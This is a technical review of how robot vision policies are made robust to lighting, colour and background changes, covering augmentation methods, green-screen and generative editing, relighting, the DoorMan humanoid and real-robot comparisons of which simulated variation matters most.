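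Greyscale works better under these lamps. The white line is 4.5 times as bright as a dark floor that reflects 0.2 in every channel, whether the light is white, warm or dim, because each lamp scales both grey values equally. A network that detects strips much brighter than their surroundings can therefore still find the line. But the yellow line, which is obvious in colour, disappears against the pale grey floor because both have the same grey value. White tape on a white floor is nearly invisible in either format.

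Training with random colours avoids fixed thresholds. It can also keep the yellow and white lines distinct if the designer limits their hue shifts, as Garcia and colleagues did for coloured cubes. The network may still fail on a floor outside the simulated range. If that range includes floors that match the lines, those training scenes contain nothing to steer by.

All three approaches can fail on a glossy floor. The reflection of a long ceiling lamp is a bright strip that passes the white threshold and stands out in greyscale. Random floor colours don't prepare a network for it if every simulated floor is matte. Béres lists matte floors as an assumption of the Duckietown simulator, and considers it mostly true of the real tiles. A reflection slides across the floor as the car moves, while a painted line stays in place, so a network given several frames could in principle learn to tell them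 apart. It could learn this only from training scenes with glossy floors.

### Tests since 2024

More recent work on the two platforms has focused on other problems. *DeepRacer on Physical Track* (2024) includes tests of obstacle avoidance with stereo cameras and lidar. In the physical tests, the car drove eight laps in each configuration, and the researchers counted how often it left the track. These counts are more informative than pass-or-fail results because they distinguish one slip from ten. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) used recordings from a real Duckiebot to correct a simulator-trained model's predictions of how the car moves, and included a test with reversed controls. It didn't set out to measure the effect of floor colour.

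The closest successor to Béres's method runs on a different low-cost robot. In *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, Díez and Aznar (2026) used 45,225 randomised simulated images and 4,556 real ones. They trained two autoencoders, one for each kind of image, that share a decoder, the part that rebuilds the image. This pushes the two networks to describe similar scenes with similar numbers, without needing matched pairs of simulated and real images. The system classified almost 91% of real test images correctly, far more than when trained on either kind alone, and it guided a robot along an indoor corridor. The 91% is accuracy on individual images, so it isn't comparable with the shares of completed laps in the Duckietown tests.

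## Repainting recorded demonstrations

Most of the small cars learned in simulators, where changing one setting gives the track a new floor. Many robot arms learn from recordings of a person steering them, and the physical scene can't be changed after it is recorded. But each recorded image is paired with a movement, so software can alter the image and keep the movement. The network then learns the same movement for a scene that looks different. As with randomised simulators, this works only if the right movement does not depend on what the software changed.

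### Simple changes to the whole image

The most common method is colour jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each training image. To change the brightness, the software multiplies every pixel by one number. A factor of 0.5 turns the red block's pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) into (0.4, 0.1, 0.1), just as halving the strength of a white lamp would. To change the hue, the software rotates every colour by the same angle around the colour circle. A rotation of 120 degrees makes the red block green, which can spoil a task whose instructions name a colour.

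Shifting the hues in a recorded image is a poor imitation of a coloured lamp. White and grey have no hue, so a white table stays white after any shift, while a bluish lamp would make it look blue. Colour jitter also applies the same change across the whole frame, so it can't move a shadow.

Random convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the colour values of that pixel and its neighbours. The software draws new weights for each image and applies them to every pixel. Ignoring the neighbours, suppose the new red value is 0.1 × red + 0.2 × green + 0.7 × blue. The red block's red value then drops from 0.8 to 0.26. Every part of the block changes in the same way, so its outline usually stays visible.

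Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, added a third operation, random overlay, which blends the image with an unrelated photograph:

new image = (1 − α) × image + α × photograph

They set α to 0.5 and took the photographs from a collection of 1.8 million scenes. The result looks like a double exposure. Where the photograph shows grass with the value (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the red block's pixel becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.2). Unlike the other two operations, an overlay can change the colour of one part of a table without changing the rest.

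### Strong changes can upset reinforcement learning

In behaviour cloning, the training target for an altered image is still the recorded movement. Reinforcement learning often has no such fixed target. A network called a critic learns to predict the future reward of a movement, and its target depends partly on its own prediction for the next moment. If heavy alterations make that prediction unreliable, the error enters the target and can spread, which is probably one reason why strong augmentation can stop training from settling.

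Hansen and Wang's remedy, soft data augmentation, separates learning to act from learning to ignore appearance. Both use the same encoder, the part of the network that condenses an image into a list of numbers. Training alternates between two objectives:

1. The robot learns to earn reward from unaltered images (apart from slight cropping).
2. The encoder receives an altered image. From its output, a small extra network tries to predict the 100 numbers that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes for the original. Training reduces the squared distance between the two lists.

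The second objective trains the encoder to represent a scene the same way whatever its colours, much as Béres did with matched pairs of images. The critic never has to predict a reward from an altered image.

Hansen and Wang tested this on a simulated arm that pushes a yellow cube onto a red disc. An attempt lasts 50 steps and earns a point for each step the cube spends on the disc, minus a small penalty for distance. The table shows scores averaged over five training runs. In both kinds of unfamiliar scene, the camera, light and textures also changed.

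| Altered images in training | Familiar scene | New colours | Video background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Random convolution, one objective | 0.2 | −3.1 | −4.9 |
| Random convolution, separate objectives | 14.4 | 1.4 | −4.5 |
| Overlay, one objective | 15.8 | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| Overlay, separate objectives | 21.3 | 18.0 | 13.9 |

With a single objective, random convolution ruined the policy even in the familiar scene. Separating the objectives fixed this, but the policy still did worse under new colours than one trained without any alterations, so the choice of alteration matters as well as stable training. Overlay worked better in both arrangements, and Hansen and Wang suggest this is because it captures more kinds of variation, such as textures and local colour changes. Scores varied by several points between runs, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

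### Recording in front of a green screen

None of these operations can replace the kitchen behind a robot with a different one. Film studios do this with a green screen, and Teoh, Patidar and colleagues (2024), in *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation*, applied the same technique to robot recordings. They call it GreenAug, and it works as follows:

1. Cover everything that doesn't matter to the task with green cloth, then record the demonstrations.
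2. Choose the exact green of the cloth and two tolerances. The software removes pixels within the first tolerance of that green, keeps those beyond the second, and partly removes those in between, which gives smooth edges.
3. Fill the gap with a texture drawn at random from a set of 5,771, and train on the result with the recorded movements.

The team also tried two variants. One fills the gap with a generated image of a kitchen or bedroom. The other trains a second network to find the background without a green screen, so that the robot can black out its surroundings while it works.

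They tested eight tasks on a real arm with two wrist cameras and one camera at its base. The tasks included opening a drawer, sweeping up coffee beans and putting jeans in a basket. For each task they recorded 50 demonstrations in front of a green screen and 50 in a living room. For testing, they moved the robot to three new places per task, chosen from kitchens, washing rooms, studies and living rooms, and made 25 attempts in each. Including additional experiments, the study used over 850 demonstrations and 8,200 test attempts, far more than most real-robot studies.

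The table shows success rates in the new places, averaged over the eight tasks. Standard augmentation means random colour changes and small shifts of the image. Generative editing finds the background with an object detector instead of a green screen, then paints in a new background.

| Training images | Recorded in living room | Recorded at green screen |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 50% | 60% |
| Standard augmentation | 64% | 77% |
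| Generative editing | 69% | 82% |
| GreenAug, random textures | – | 91% |
| GreenAug, generated rooms | – | 77% |
| GreenAug, learned mask | – | 58% |

Teoh and colleagues report that GreenAug beat no augmentation by 65%, standard augmentation by 29% and generative editing by 21%. These are relative gains over averages of 55%, 70% and 75%, which pool both sets of recordings. On the green-screen recordings alone, GreenAug led by 31, 14 and 9 percentage points. This comparison is fairer because the other methods also did better with those recordings. Perhaps the plain cloth gave the network fewer background details to rely on.

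GreenAug's lead over generative editing also varied by task. It was 20 points ahead at putting a cube in a drawer, but the two methods tied at opening a drawer.

Random textures beat realistic rooms by 14 points, which matches the earlier simulator results, where variety mattered more than realism. In another test on two tasks, plain colours raised success from 48% to 65%, computer-generated noise patterns to 66%, and the usual set of textures to 87%. Altering only a quarter of the frames raised success to 73%, so a screen that doesn't fill every view is still useful.

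The simple method, GreenAug, is also faster, taking 0.009 seconds per image compared with 2.53 seconds for generative editing. The cup-stacking task has about 88,000 images, assuming one per camera per step, so processing them would take about 13 minutes with GreenAug and 62 hours with generative editing.

Generative editing and the learned mask both made errors in finding the background. In wrist-camera images, generative editing sometimes treated the gripper as background and painted over it. The learned mask was meant to remove the background altogether, but it often left parts of an unfamiliar room visible, which probably explains why it did no better than the unaltered green-screen recordings. Green-screen masks have flaws too, and the team had to tune the tolerances for each task.

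The same method can repaint an object. After training on recordings in which a green cup was covered in random textures, the robot picked up a soft toy in 84% of attempts and cubes in 32%. With the unaltered recordings, it never picked up either. But its success with cups fell from 95% to 83%. The team suggests that the strong changes made shapes harder to recognise.

GreenAug doesn't change the light on the objects. The new places presumably had different lighting as well as backgrounds, but the study didn't vary the two separately, so its 91% isn't a measure of robustness to lighting changes.

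### Painting in objects that were never there

A green screen helps only with new recordings. *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROSIE, which uses text descriptions to edit ordinary footage, including the large collections that already exist. A language model proposes a change, such as a striped tablecloth. An object detector marks the table in each frame, leaving out the robot's arm and the object it is handling. An image generator then paints the tablecloth into the marked area (inpainting). If the edit changes the task, the software also rewrites the instruction.

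The researchers started from RT-1, a policy trained on 130,000 demonstrations collected with 13 robots over 17 months. They trained it further on equal shares of original and edited recordings, then compared the new policy with the original RT-1 in 243 real trials.

| Test | Trials | RT-1 | With edited recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can on a new tablecloth or by a sink | 80 | 33% | 71% |
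| Put a can in a sink | 10 | 0% | 60% |
| Pick up a cloth | 20 | 25% | 75% |
| Put a bag of crisps in a cluttered drawer | 40 | 38% | 55% |
| Pick up a can among other cans | 27 | 33% | 37% |

The results for the sink and the cloth are the most striking. The edited recordings showed a sink painted over an open drawer and a cloth painted over a bag of crisps, and the robot then handled tasks with a real sink and a real cloth. The gain on new surfaces is also large, but the team had painted in tablecloths and sinks, and the test used the same kinds of change. The improvement among other cans is one extra success in 27. The trials did not include colour jitter, so they don't show how much of the gain a simpler method could achieve.

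ROSIE edits each frame separately, so a painted tablecloth can change its pattern from one frame to the next. Yu and colleagues saw no resulting loss in their policy's performance. Newer systems generate whole videos, and *EMMA* (2025) also keeps the views from several cameras consistent.

In *ERMV* (2025), adding edited recordings to the training data raised a real robot's success rate from 2% to 89% in an unfamiliar, cluttered scene. It also raised the rate from 52% to 91% in the original scene, where nothing looked new, so part of the benefit probably came from having more data.

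### Relighting the recording

Editing the objects and backgrounds in a recorded demonstration does little to imitate new lighting, because a cup filmed under a white ceiling lamp keeps its highlights and shadow when software pastes it into a dim yellow kitchen. In *RoboAug* (2026), a policy trained with an earlier generative editor performed poorly under strong shadows and large changes in the tint of the light. On one task it succeeded in 30% of attempts, compared with 75% for the paper's own method. The paper's method combined new backgrounds with training that compares regions of the image, and it did not generate new lighting either.

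*RoboLight* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction of light can matter a lot. The team trained a policy to stack three cubes under purple light in a curtained box with eight lamps. Halving the blue part of the light cut success from 70% to 40%, while halving the light from the lamps on the right cut it to 10%. With 20 attempts per condition, it is uncertain which change does more harm. Either way, colour jitter can't imitate a change in the light's direction.

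The team can produce correct shadows without any image generator, because light adds up. If I₁ is the image under the left lamp alone and I₂ the image under the right one, the image under both is

I = I₁ + I₂

Each image contains the shadows from its own lamp, so their sum contains both sets. Weighting the two images before adding them can give any balance of brightness between the lamps.

Adding images taken under separate lamps works only with raw sensor values. Ordinary image files compress bright values, typically by storing roughly the raw value to the power 1/2.2. If a surface measures 0.2 under each of two lamps, it should measure 0.4 with both on, which the file stores as 0.66. Adding the stored values from the two separate images, 0.48 each, gives 0.96, which is far too bright.

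Jin and colleagues had the robot repeat each recorded movement under different lamps, then mixed the resulting 2,800 recordings to produce 196,000. Policies trained on the mixed images succeeded in 65%, 80% and 25% of attempts at three tasks, compared with 70%, 95% and 35% for policies trained on real recordings under the same light. Small errors in the repeated movements add up until the recordings no longer match, so someone has to check them. The method also can't add light from a lamp that wasn't used in the recordings.

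Relighting older recordings requires guesswork about the surfaces in them. In *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a network to estimate the reflectance, roughness, orientation and distance of every surface in the first frame. Their software then calculates how these surfaces would look under a new light, and a video generator applies the new lighting to the rest of the recording. The estimates rely on what the network has learned about typical scenes because, as the first section explained, you can't tell from one pixel how much of its colour comes from the lamp and how much from the surface.

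A robot arm attempted two tasks under six unfamiliar lights, putting a plastic pear on a plate and fitting a square nut over a peg, with 20 attempts for each light and task. The reported gain from relit recordings over training with cropped images alone is 38.75 percentage points, but this averages the rates of reaching the object and finishing the task. The arm finished the task in about 20% of attempts with relit recordings, 9% with cropping alone and 5% with added colour jitter. In the nut task, relit recordings raised the rate of reaching the object from 18% to 96%, but the arm finished in only 29% of attempts.

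These results were modest even though the team had relit the recordings to match the six test lights. The arm almost never finished the task under intense red, green or blue light. The estimated lighting was too diffuse and missed the strong reflections on the plastic pear.

*RoHIL* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for reinforcement learning with human corrections. The team generated four relit versions of each recording, keeping the movements and rewards unchanged. They then tested the real arm, which sees through a wrist camera, under changed light, at 60% on their own scale of difference. The table compares the policy's results across 60 attempts per task with those of the same kind of policy before this extra training.

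| Task | Original policy | After training on relit recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory module | 43% | 100% |
| Insert a USB plug | 50% | 100% |
| Wipe a table | 33% | 87% |
| Flip a circuit breaker | 13% | 83% |

Altered images could damage reinforcement learning here too. When the team used only relit images of the robot's own experience, success with the USB plug fell to 33% under the original light and reached just 57% under the new one. Keeping 75% original images in that part of the training data raised success to 77% and 67%, respectively. Also adding penalties for drifting away from the original policy raised both to 100%.

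Zhang and colleagues did not compare relighting with colour jitter, so the benefit of realistic shadows remains unmeasured. Relighting is also slow, taking 6.8 hours for 8,000 steps from one camera.

### Whether one kind of variety helps with another

*A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (Wang, 2025) tested whether training with one kind of variety, such as lighting, also prepares a policy for other changes, such as a new table. If it did, a designer could vary one thing and skip the rest. Wang used a simulator, which can render each change correctly instead of editing pixels, and trained policies with one extra kind of variety at a time. The table shows the policies' average success rates over six tasks.

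| Varied in training | New camera position | New light | New table texture | New table height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 25% | 56% | 12% | 50% |
| Camera position | 77% | 28% | 8% | 17% |
| Light | 24% | 76% | 16% | 53% |
| Table texture | 28% | 45% | 75% | 39% |
| Table height | 16% | 63% | 18% | 73% |
| Type of robot arm | 30% | 52% | 20% | 56% |

Wang concludes that the different kinds of variety reinforce each other, but the results give little support for this. Each kind helped greatly with the change it imitated, while the largest gain on any other change was eight points. Varying only the camera halved success under new light, probably because the policy had to learn 100 viewpoints and rarely saw the standard one. Varying only the texture of the table also lowered success under new light, from 56% to 45%.

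These experiments did not test pairs of factors, so they can't show whether varying light and texture together has a drawback. Wang also trained a policy in simulation while varying camera, light, object colour and table height at once, then tested it on a real low-cost arm. It grasped a cube in 44% of attempts, compared with 28% for a policy trained without this variety. A designer who expects new lamps and new tables should therefore vary both during training.

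### The recorded movement stays the same

Repainting alters the recorded images but leaves the recorded actions unchanged. If software moved a cup ten centimetres to the left in the image, the recorded gripper would still close on the old spot, and the network would learn to reach for the wrong place. Yu and colleagues could turn a bag of crisps into a cloth because the same grasp works for both. Teoh and colleagues give mugs with different handles as an example where the same grasp wouldn't work. A policy trained on repainted recordings can still memorise positions, as the models tested on LIBERO did.

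*ReShoot* (2026) applies domain randomisation to recordings, using a video generator instead of a simulator, and keeps the recorded movements. Other systems generate new movements as well as new images. In *Real2Edit2Real* (2025), a policy trained to put a mug in a basket did better with demonstrations generated from one to five recordings than with 50 real recordings.

*Novel Demonstration Generation with Gaussian Splatting Enables Robust One-Shot Manipulation* (2025) describes a method that rebuilds the recorded scene in 3D so that software can move the objects, adjust the robot's movement to match, and change the lighting. Policies trained on 3,200 demonstrations generated this way averaged over 80% success on three real tasks under changed lighting. They outperformed policies trained on 200 real recordings with colour jitter and policies trained on 1,800 generated demonstrations that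 varied only the objects' positions. The last comparison suggests that the new lighting helped, though the larger number of demonstrations may explain part of the gain.

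## A humanoid that opens doors it has never seen

Software that repaints recordings has to keep the recorded movement. A simulator can vary a scene's appearance just as freely and also produce the right movement for each new situation the robot gets into. Perhaps the strongest case for doing this on a large scale is DoorMan, which opens doors with a humanoid robot. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), Xue, He and colleagues at NVIDIA and three universities trained DoorMan entirely in simulation, then ran it on real doors without further training.

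The robot is a Unitree G1, a humanoid with three-fingered hands and a single colour camera. It starts one metre in front of a closed door and succeeds if it reaches a point one metre beyond the frame. The tests covered three kinds of door: lever doors that open away from the robot (push lever), lever doors that open towards it (pull lever), and doors with a push bar like those on fire exits.

### A teacher that never sees a picture

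Training has three stages, all on top of an existing controller that handles walking and balance:

1. A teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning without a camera. The simulator gives it the exact position of the door and handle and the forces on its hands. It also saves snapshots of attempts that got as far as, say, grasping the handle, and starts some later attempts from there. Without these snapshots, the teacher didn't learn the task.
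2. A student policy receives camera images and joint angles, and controls the simulated robot. At each step the teacher supplies the movement it would have made from the same position, and the student learns to match it. This is the DAgger method from the first section, with software in place of the human expert.
3. The student practises alone, with a reward that depends mainly on getting through the door. The teacher always knew where the handle was, so it never had to look. In this stage the student learned to keep the handle in view, and its success rate in simulation rose from 50–70% to 81–86%.

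The teacher receives no image, so the designers can change the door's colour and the lighting in the simulator as often as they like without affecting the teacher's recommended movement.

Producing the images takes a lot of computation. Xue and colleagues report that the first stage took six hours on one graphics processor, the second 24 hours on 32, and the third 12 hours on 64.

### A new material every second

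The team covered every surface with physically based materials, which specify how a surface reflects light as well as its colour. Brushed steel, for example, gets a blurred highlight and varnished wood a sharp one. The simulator made several variants of each material by changing its tint and the placement of its pattern. About once a second, it gave one object a new material, so a door could turn from oak to steel while the robot was reaching for the handle.

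The team lit the simulated scenes with dome lights. A dome light is a panoramic picture wrapped around the scene, and each point of the picture emits light of its own colour and brightness. If the picture shows an office, its window lights the scene from one side and its ceiling panels light it from above. Changing the picture therefore changes the strength, tint and direction of the light together, along with the highlights and reflections. The team used 5,233 pictures of indoor and outdoor places at various times of day, in addition to those that came with the simulator.

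The team matched the simulated camera to the real one, then slightly varied its position, direction and lens. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025), a sister project with the same robot and type of camera, shifted the camera by up to 5 cm and turned it by up to about 6 degrees. DoorMan's simulator also imitated motion blur and a real camera's automatic white balance in the student's training images.

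The doors varied in shape and weight too. Panels were 80 to 110 cm wide, handles were 85 to 95 cm above the floor, and the hinges and springs differed in stiffness.

### What each kind of variety added

The team trained the policy under six settings to measure the effect of visual variety. In the plainest, every object had the same reflective grey coating. The table shows success rates on doors the policy had not seen in training. The percentages are consistent with 120 attempts for each type of door under each setting.

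| Surfaces in training | Varied light | Push lever | Pull lever | Push bar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All grey | No | 10.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 11.9% |
| Flat colours | Yes | 67.5% | 65.8% | 70.0% | 67.8% |
| A tenth of the materials | No | 58.3% | 50.8% | 76.7% | 61.9% |
| A tenth of the materials | Yes | 79.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| All materials | No | 73.3% | 55.8% | 76.7% | 68.6% |
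| All materials | Yes | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 83.9% |

With all the materials in use, keeping the light constant lowered the success rate by 12.5 percentage points on the push lever, 25.0 on the pull lever and 8.3 on the push bar. Xue and colleagues describe the loss as 15–30%. If this means the share of successes lost, it roughly fits the push lever (15%) and the pull lever (31%), but not the push bar (10%). With 120 attempts per figure, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about ten points, so the push bar may not have needed varied light. With a tenth of the materials, varied light added only one success in 120 on that door.

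A small error in locating a push bar probably matters little because the bar is wide. A lever is small, and pulling a door open takes the longest series of movements of the three tasks, so a slightly worse view at every step has more chances to ruin the attempt.

Flat colours with varied light raised the average from about 12% to 68%. In an all-grey scene, a network can learn to find the handle by its usual shade against the panel, and random colours make that rule useless. But the team did not test grey surfaces under varied light, or flat colours under fixed light, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from colour and how much from light. Tobin and colleagues' experiment with sets of textures had the same gap.

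Replacing the flat colours with the full set of materials added another 15 to 18 points. Xue and colleagues liken the flat-colour setting to the methods of 2017, and credit the improvement to the richer materials and light of modern rendering. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older method, because Tobin and colleagues used gradients and checked patterns as well as flat colours.

It is also unclear whether the materials helped because they were realistic or just because they had patterns. If all surfaces have flat colours, nearly every sharp edge in the image is the edge of an object or a shadow. A real door may have dark wood grain or a poster on it, and a network that has never seen such markings could mistake one for a lever. Training with any strong pattern, even an unrealistic one, would teach it not to. The green-screen experiments support this explanation, since random textures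 beat both plain colours and realistic rooms. The DoorMan table has no row for unrealistic patterns, which would have helped to settle the question.

Using a tenth of the materials raised the average from 68% to 78%, and adding the rest raised it by only six more points.

### Simulated doors and real ones

These attempts almost certainly ran in simulation, though the paper doesn't state this outright. The team set aside textures for testing in the simulator, and the best row of the table, with success rates from 80.8 to 85.8%, exactly matches the student's simulated success at the end of training. Testing the six settings on hardware would have required 2,160 attempts by a humanoid, many with policies that nearly always failed.

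An "unseen" door in the table is therefore a new door from the same simulator, which favours the policy that trained on the simulator's full variety. It also means the 12% average for the all-grey setting does not estimate how that policy would do in a real corridor, where it might do better or worse.

On real doors, DoorMan succeeded in 83% of attempts. Expert operators who steered the same robot through a virtual-reality headset succeeded in 80%, and novices with less than a day's practice in 60%. DoorMan was also about a quarter faster than the experts and almost a third faster than the novices. Photographs show varied doors and locations, none of which the team had recreated in the simulator.

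Xue and colleagues do not report how many real doors, sites or attempts these percentages cover, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error. For example, 25, 24 and 18 successes in 30 attempts each would give the same three percentages, and the robot would then have beaten the experts by one success.

The comparison with people is mostly about movement rather than vision. The operators struggled to follow the curved path of the door because they could not feel the spring in the handle or the resistance of the hinge, whereas a person opening the same door by hand would rarely fail. The team did not change the lighting at a real door and count the failures, so the physical results don't show how much varied light helped there. Xue and colleagues list three common failures, in which the robot gets stuck on the frame, misjudges a distance, or meets a door in a state that the simulator did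 not model, and only the second is clearly a matter of vision.

### Lighting in other humanoid training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *VLK*, copying real rooms into the simulator. They scanned a laboratory and an apartment with a phone and rebuilt them in 3D. Their software generated movements for a G1 through these rooms, then rendered what its camera would have seen. They used these images and movements to train a policy that started from PI-0.5.

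To test visual randomisation, they had the simulated robot walk to objects in the laboratory while the light and camera varied.

| Varied in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Camera | 48% |
| Light | 87% |
| Both | 90% |

Training with varied light closed almost the whole gap, and the training ranges help explain why. The dome light's brightness varied almost fourfold and its direction was unrestricted, while the camera moved by at most 2 cm and turned by at most 3 degrees. If the test used similar ranges, it challenged the policy far more with changes in light than with changes in viewpoint. The ranking therefore applies to these ranges, and the factors rank differently in the real-robot trials in the next section.

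This result also applies only to walking, as the team did not repeat the comparison for the harder task of picking up boxes. The team ran its real-world trials in the two environments it had scanned, with the furniture rearranged, and did not use them to compare policies trained with and without varied light.

In *VIRAL*, the humanoid walks between two tables, puts down one object and picks up another. Removing all visual randomisation cut its simulated success by 35%, and removing variation in only the materials, dome light or camera positions also reduced it. The loss was much larger in DoorMan, where the all-grey policy had 86% fewer successes than the best one. The two projects used different tasks and vision networks, so the reason for this difference is uncertain. The *VIRAL* team reports 54 successes in 59 consecutive attempts on the real robot. It also filmed the robot working under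 other lights and with other tablecloths, but published no success rates for these changes.

Policies trained on more varied recordings may need less randomisation. In *LocoManiLab*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained twelve humanoid policies on simulated household tasks in five kinds of room, then changed the textures and lighting. PI-0.5, one of the four strongest models, fell from 84.4% to 83.5% on tasks that need a single skill, and the other three also lost little or nothing. On tasks with several steps, all four lost between 4 and 7 points. Diffusion Policy, a smaller baseline model, fell from 27.6% to 10.0% on the single-skill tasks.

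VLK also started from PI-0.5, and reached 41% when trained without visual variety. PI-0.5's earlier training on other robots' data evidently did not protect it there. One likely reason is that the VLK policy tested here was trained in a single laboratory under constant light, whereas the household recordings covered many rooms. The two tests may also have changed the light by different amounts.

### A task that doesn't need colour

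A door handle works the same way whatever its colour, so the designers could repaint everything without changing the correct movement. OpenAI's team could not recolour the Rubik's Cube as freely, because its colours determine which moves solve it.

DoorMan's training goes further and makes colour nearly useless. Materials change during an attempt, so the robot can't even rely on the handle staying the same colour for a few seconds. It can still rely on shape, since a lever sticks out near one edge of the panel, at about waist height, and casts a shadow. *GeoLoco* (2026), which describes a humanoid that uses a camera to walk over uneven ground, varies the strength, colour and direction of the light and the material of the ground for the same reason. Its stated aim is to make the policy rely on the terrain's 3D shape instead of its surface texture.

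DoorMan's success rates are therefore evidence that a policy can learn to ignore colour, but they are almost no evidence about whether it can still use colour. A version with a greyscale camera might open doors just as well, though the team did not try one. Some real doors use colour to convey information, such as an electronic lock with a red or green light, or an emergency exit with a red bar that sets off an alarm. DoorMan's training would not teach the robot to treat that bar differently from any other.

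## Ten thousand real trials on which variation matters

Varied light helped the humanoids a lot, but most of those comparisons ran in a simulator. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (March 2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen ran a much larger comparison on a real two-armed robot and got a different ranking. They trained many versions of one vision-language-action model, each on a different kind of simulated variation. Shifting the table and the camera by a few centimetres helped more than changing the light or the background.

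### The simulator and its own results

The team used a simulator that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RoboTwin 2.0*. It has 50 tasks for two-armed robots and generates its own demonstrations. A language model writes a program for each task, and the simulator runs it ten times. A second model uses the images to identify what went wrong, so that the first can correct the program. Nobody has to steer the robot, and every demonstration can take place in a new scene.

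| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Clutter | Extra objects from a set of 731, leaving out any that resemble the target |
| Background | Table and wall textures from a set of 11,000 |
| Light | Colour, type, strength and position of the lamps |
| Table height | Up to 3 cm |
| Instruction | Different wordings of the same request |

For tests on a real robot, Chen and colleagues also shifted the simulated camera by up to 1 cm to allow for errors in its measured position.

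The team tested four real tasks, such as stacking bowls and handing over a block. A model trained on 10 real demonstrations at a tidy table succeeded in 9.0% of attempts when the table was cluttered and the background unfamiliar. Adding 1,000 simulated demonstrations raised this to 42.0%, and the simulated demonstrations alone gave 29.5%. The team reports these as relative gains of 367% and 228%, which sound large because the starting rate was low. At a tidy table with a familiar background, the rate rose from 29.5% to 43.0%.

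The better models were also trained on at least 100 times as many demonstrations, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Chen and colleagues isolated it in simulation by training two models on 9,600 demonstrations, either with or without variation, and testing them in varied scenes. The variation raised success from 24.9% to 29.1% for π0 and from 14.6% to 24.8% for RDT, a model built for two-armed robots. These gains are far smaller than the headline figures.

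### Ten versions of one model

Jin and colleagues used OpenVLA-OFT with a single camera facing the robot's workspace. The five tasks were pressing a bell, putting an empty cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls, and picking up two bottles at once. For each task and each kind of variety, they trained on 100 simulated demonstrations and no real ones. They replaced varied instructions with camera position as the fifth kind of variety.

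On the real robot, the researchers started from a plain white table with familiar objects and changed one thing at a time. They tried three other table surfaces, three lamp positions with different colours, unfamiliar objects of the same type, and two, four or eight distractors. They also moved the objects between positions on a grid. They ran 1,560 trials on each of the ten versions of the model, or 15,600 in this experiment alone.

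The table shows success rates averaged over the five tasks. The simulated tests used textures, objects, lights, camera positions and table heights that were not in the model's training data.

| Varied in training | Simulated tests | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 21.8% | 8.4% |
| Light | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Background | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% |
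| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| Height, camera and distractors | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| Height, camera and light | 44.8% | 30.8% |
| Height, camera and background | 46.2% | 34.2% |
| All five | 52.8% | 37.8% |

The order is the same in both columns, which suggests that a simulator can at least show which kind of variety is worth adding. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had also found the same ranking of changes by difficulty in simulation and on a real robot.

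Jin and colleagues call table height and camera position spatial factors, and the other three appearance factors. They conclude that spatial variety matters most for transfer to the real robot. With this many trials, chance alone can separate two versions by two or three points, so the spatial factors' lead is much too large to be explained by luck in the trials. However, the team reports no repeated training runs, and another run with the same settings might have scored somewhat differently.

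The effect of appearance once the spatial factors vary is harder to measure, because no version varied height and camera alone. The closest version also varied distractors, which had little effect by themselves, and its success rate was 28.4%. Replacing distractors with light added 2.4 points, which could be chance, and replacing them with background added 5.8. Keeping the distractors and adding both light and background raised success by 9.4 points, to 37.8%. Appearance therefore still made a clear difference, and most of it probably came from the background.

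The paper also gives identical detailed counts for the bell and bottle tasks in the three mixed versions, and the bell counts contradict the percentages given elsewhere in the paper. Leaving the bell task out of the averages does not change the ranking of the ten versions.

### A cup on a coaster

The cup task had twice as many trials as the others. The table shows the number of successes in each condition.

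| Varied in training | Unchanged scene (of 40) | New surface (of 120) | New light (of 120) | Distractors (of 120) | New cup or coaster (of 120) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 5% |
| Distractors | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 7% |
| Light | 6 | 9 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 9% |
| Background | 8 | 16 | 16 | 3 | 10 | 10% |
| Camera position | 13 | 12 | 35 | 12 | 22 | 18% |
| Table height | 16 | 24 | 43 | 14 | 32 | 25% |
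| Height, camera and distractors | 21 | 28 | 32 | 26 | 30 | 26% |
| Height, camera and light | 19 | 29 | 50 | 12 | 35 | 28% |
| Height, camera and background | 23 | 42 | 51 | 23 | 35 | 33% |
| All five | 22 | 42 | 53 | 38 | 58 | 41% |

Under new lamps, the model trained with varied light succeeded 17 times, while the one trained with varied table heights succeeded 43 times. The table-height model was also much better when nothing had changed, which helps explain this seemingly odd result. Making a robot robust to lighting gains very little if it puts the cup down two centimetres from the coaster, because it then fails under every lamp.

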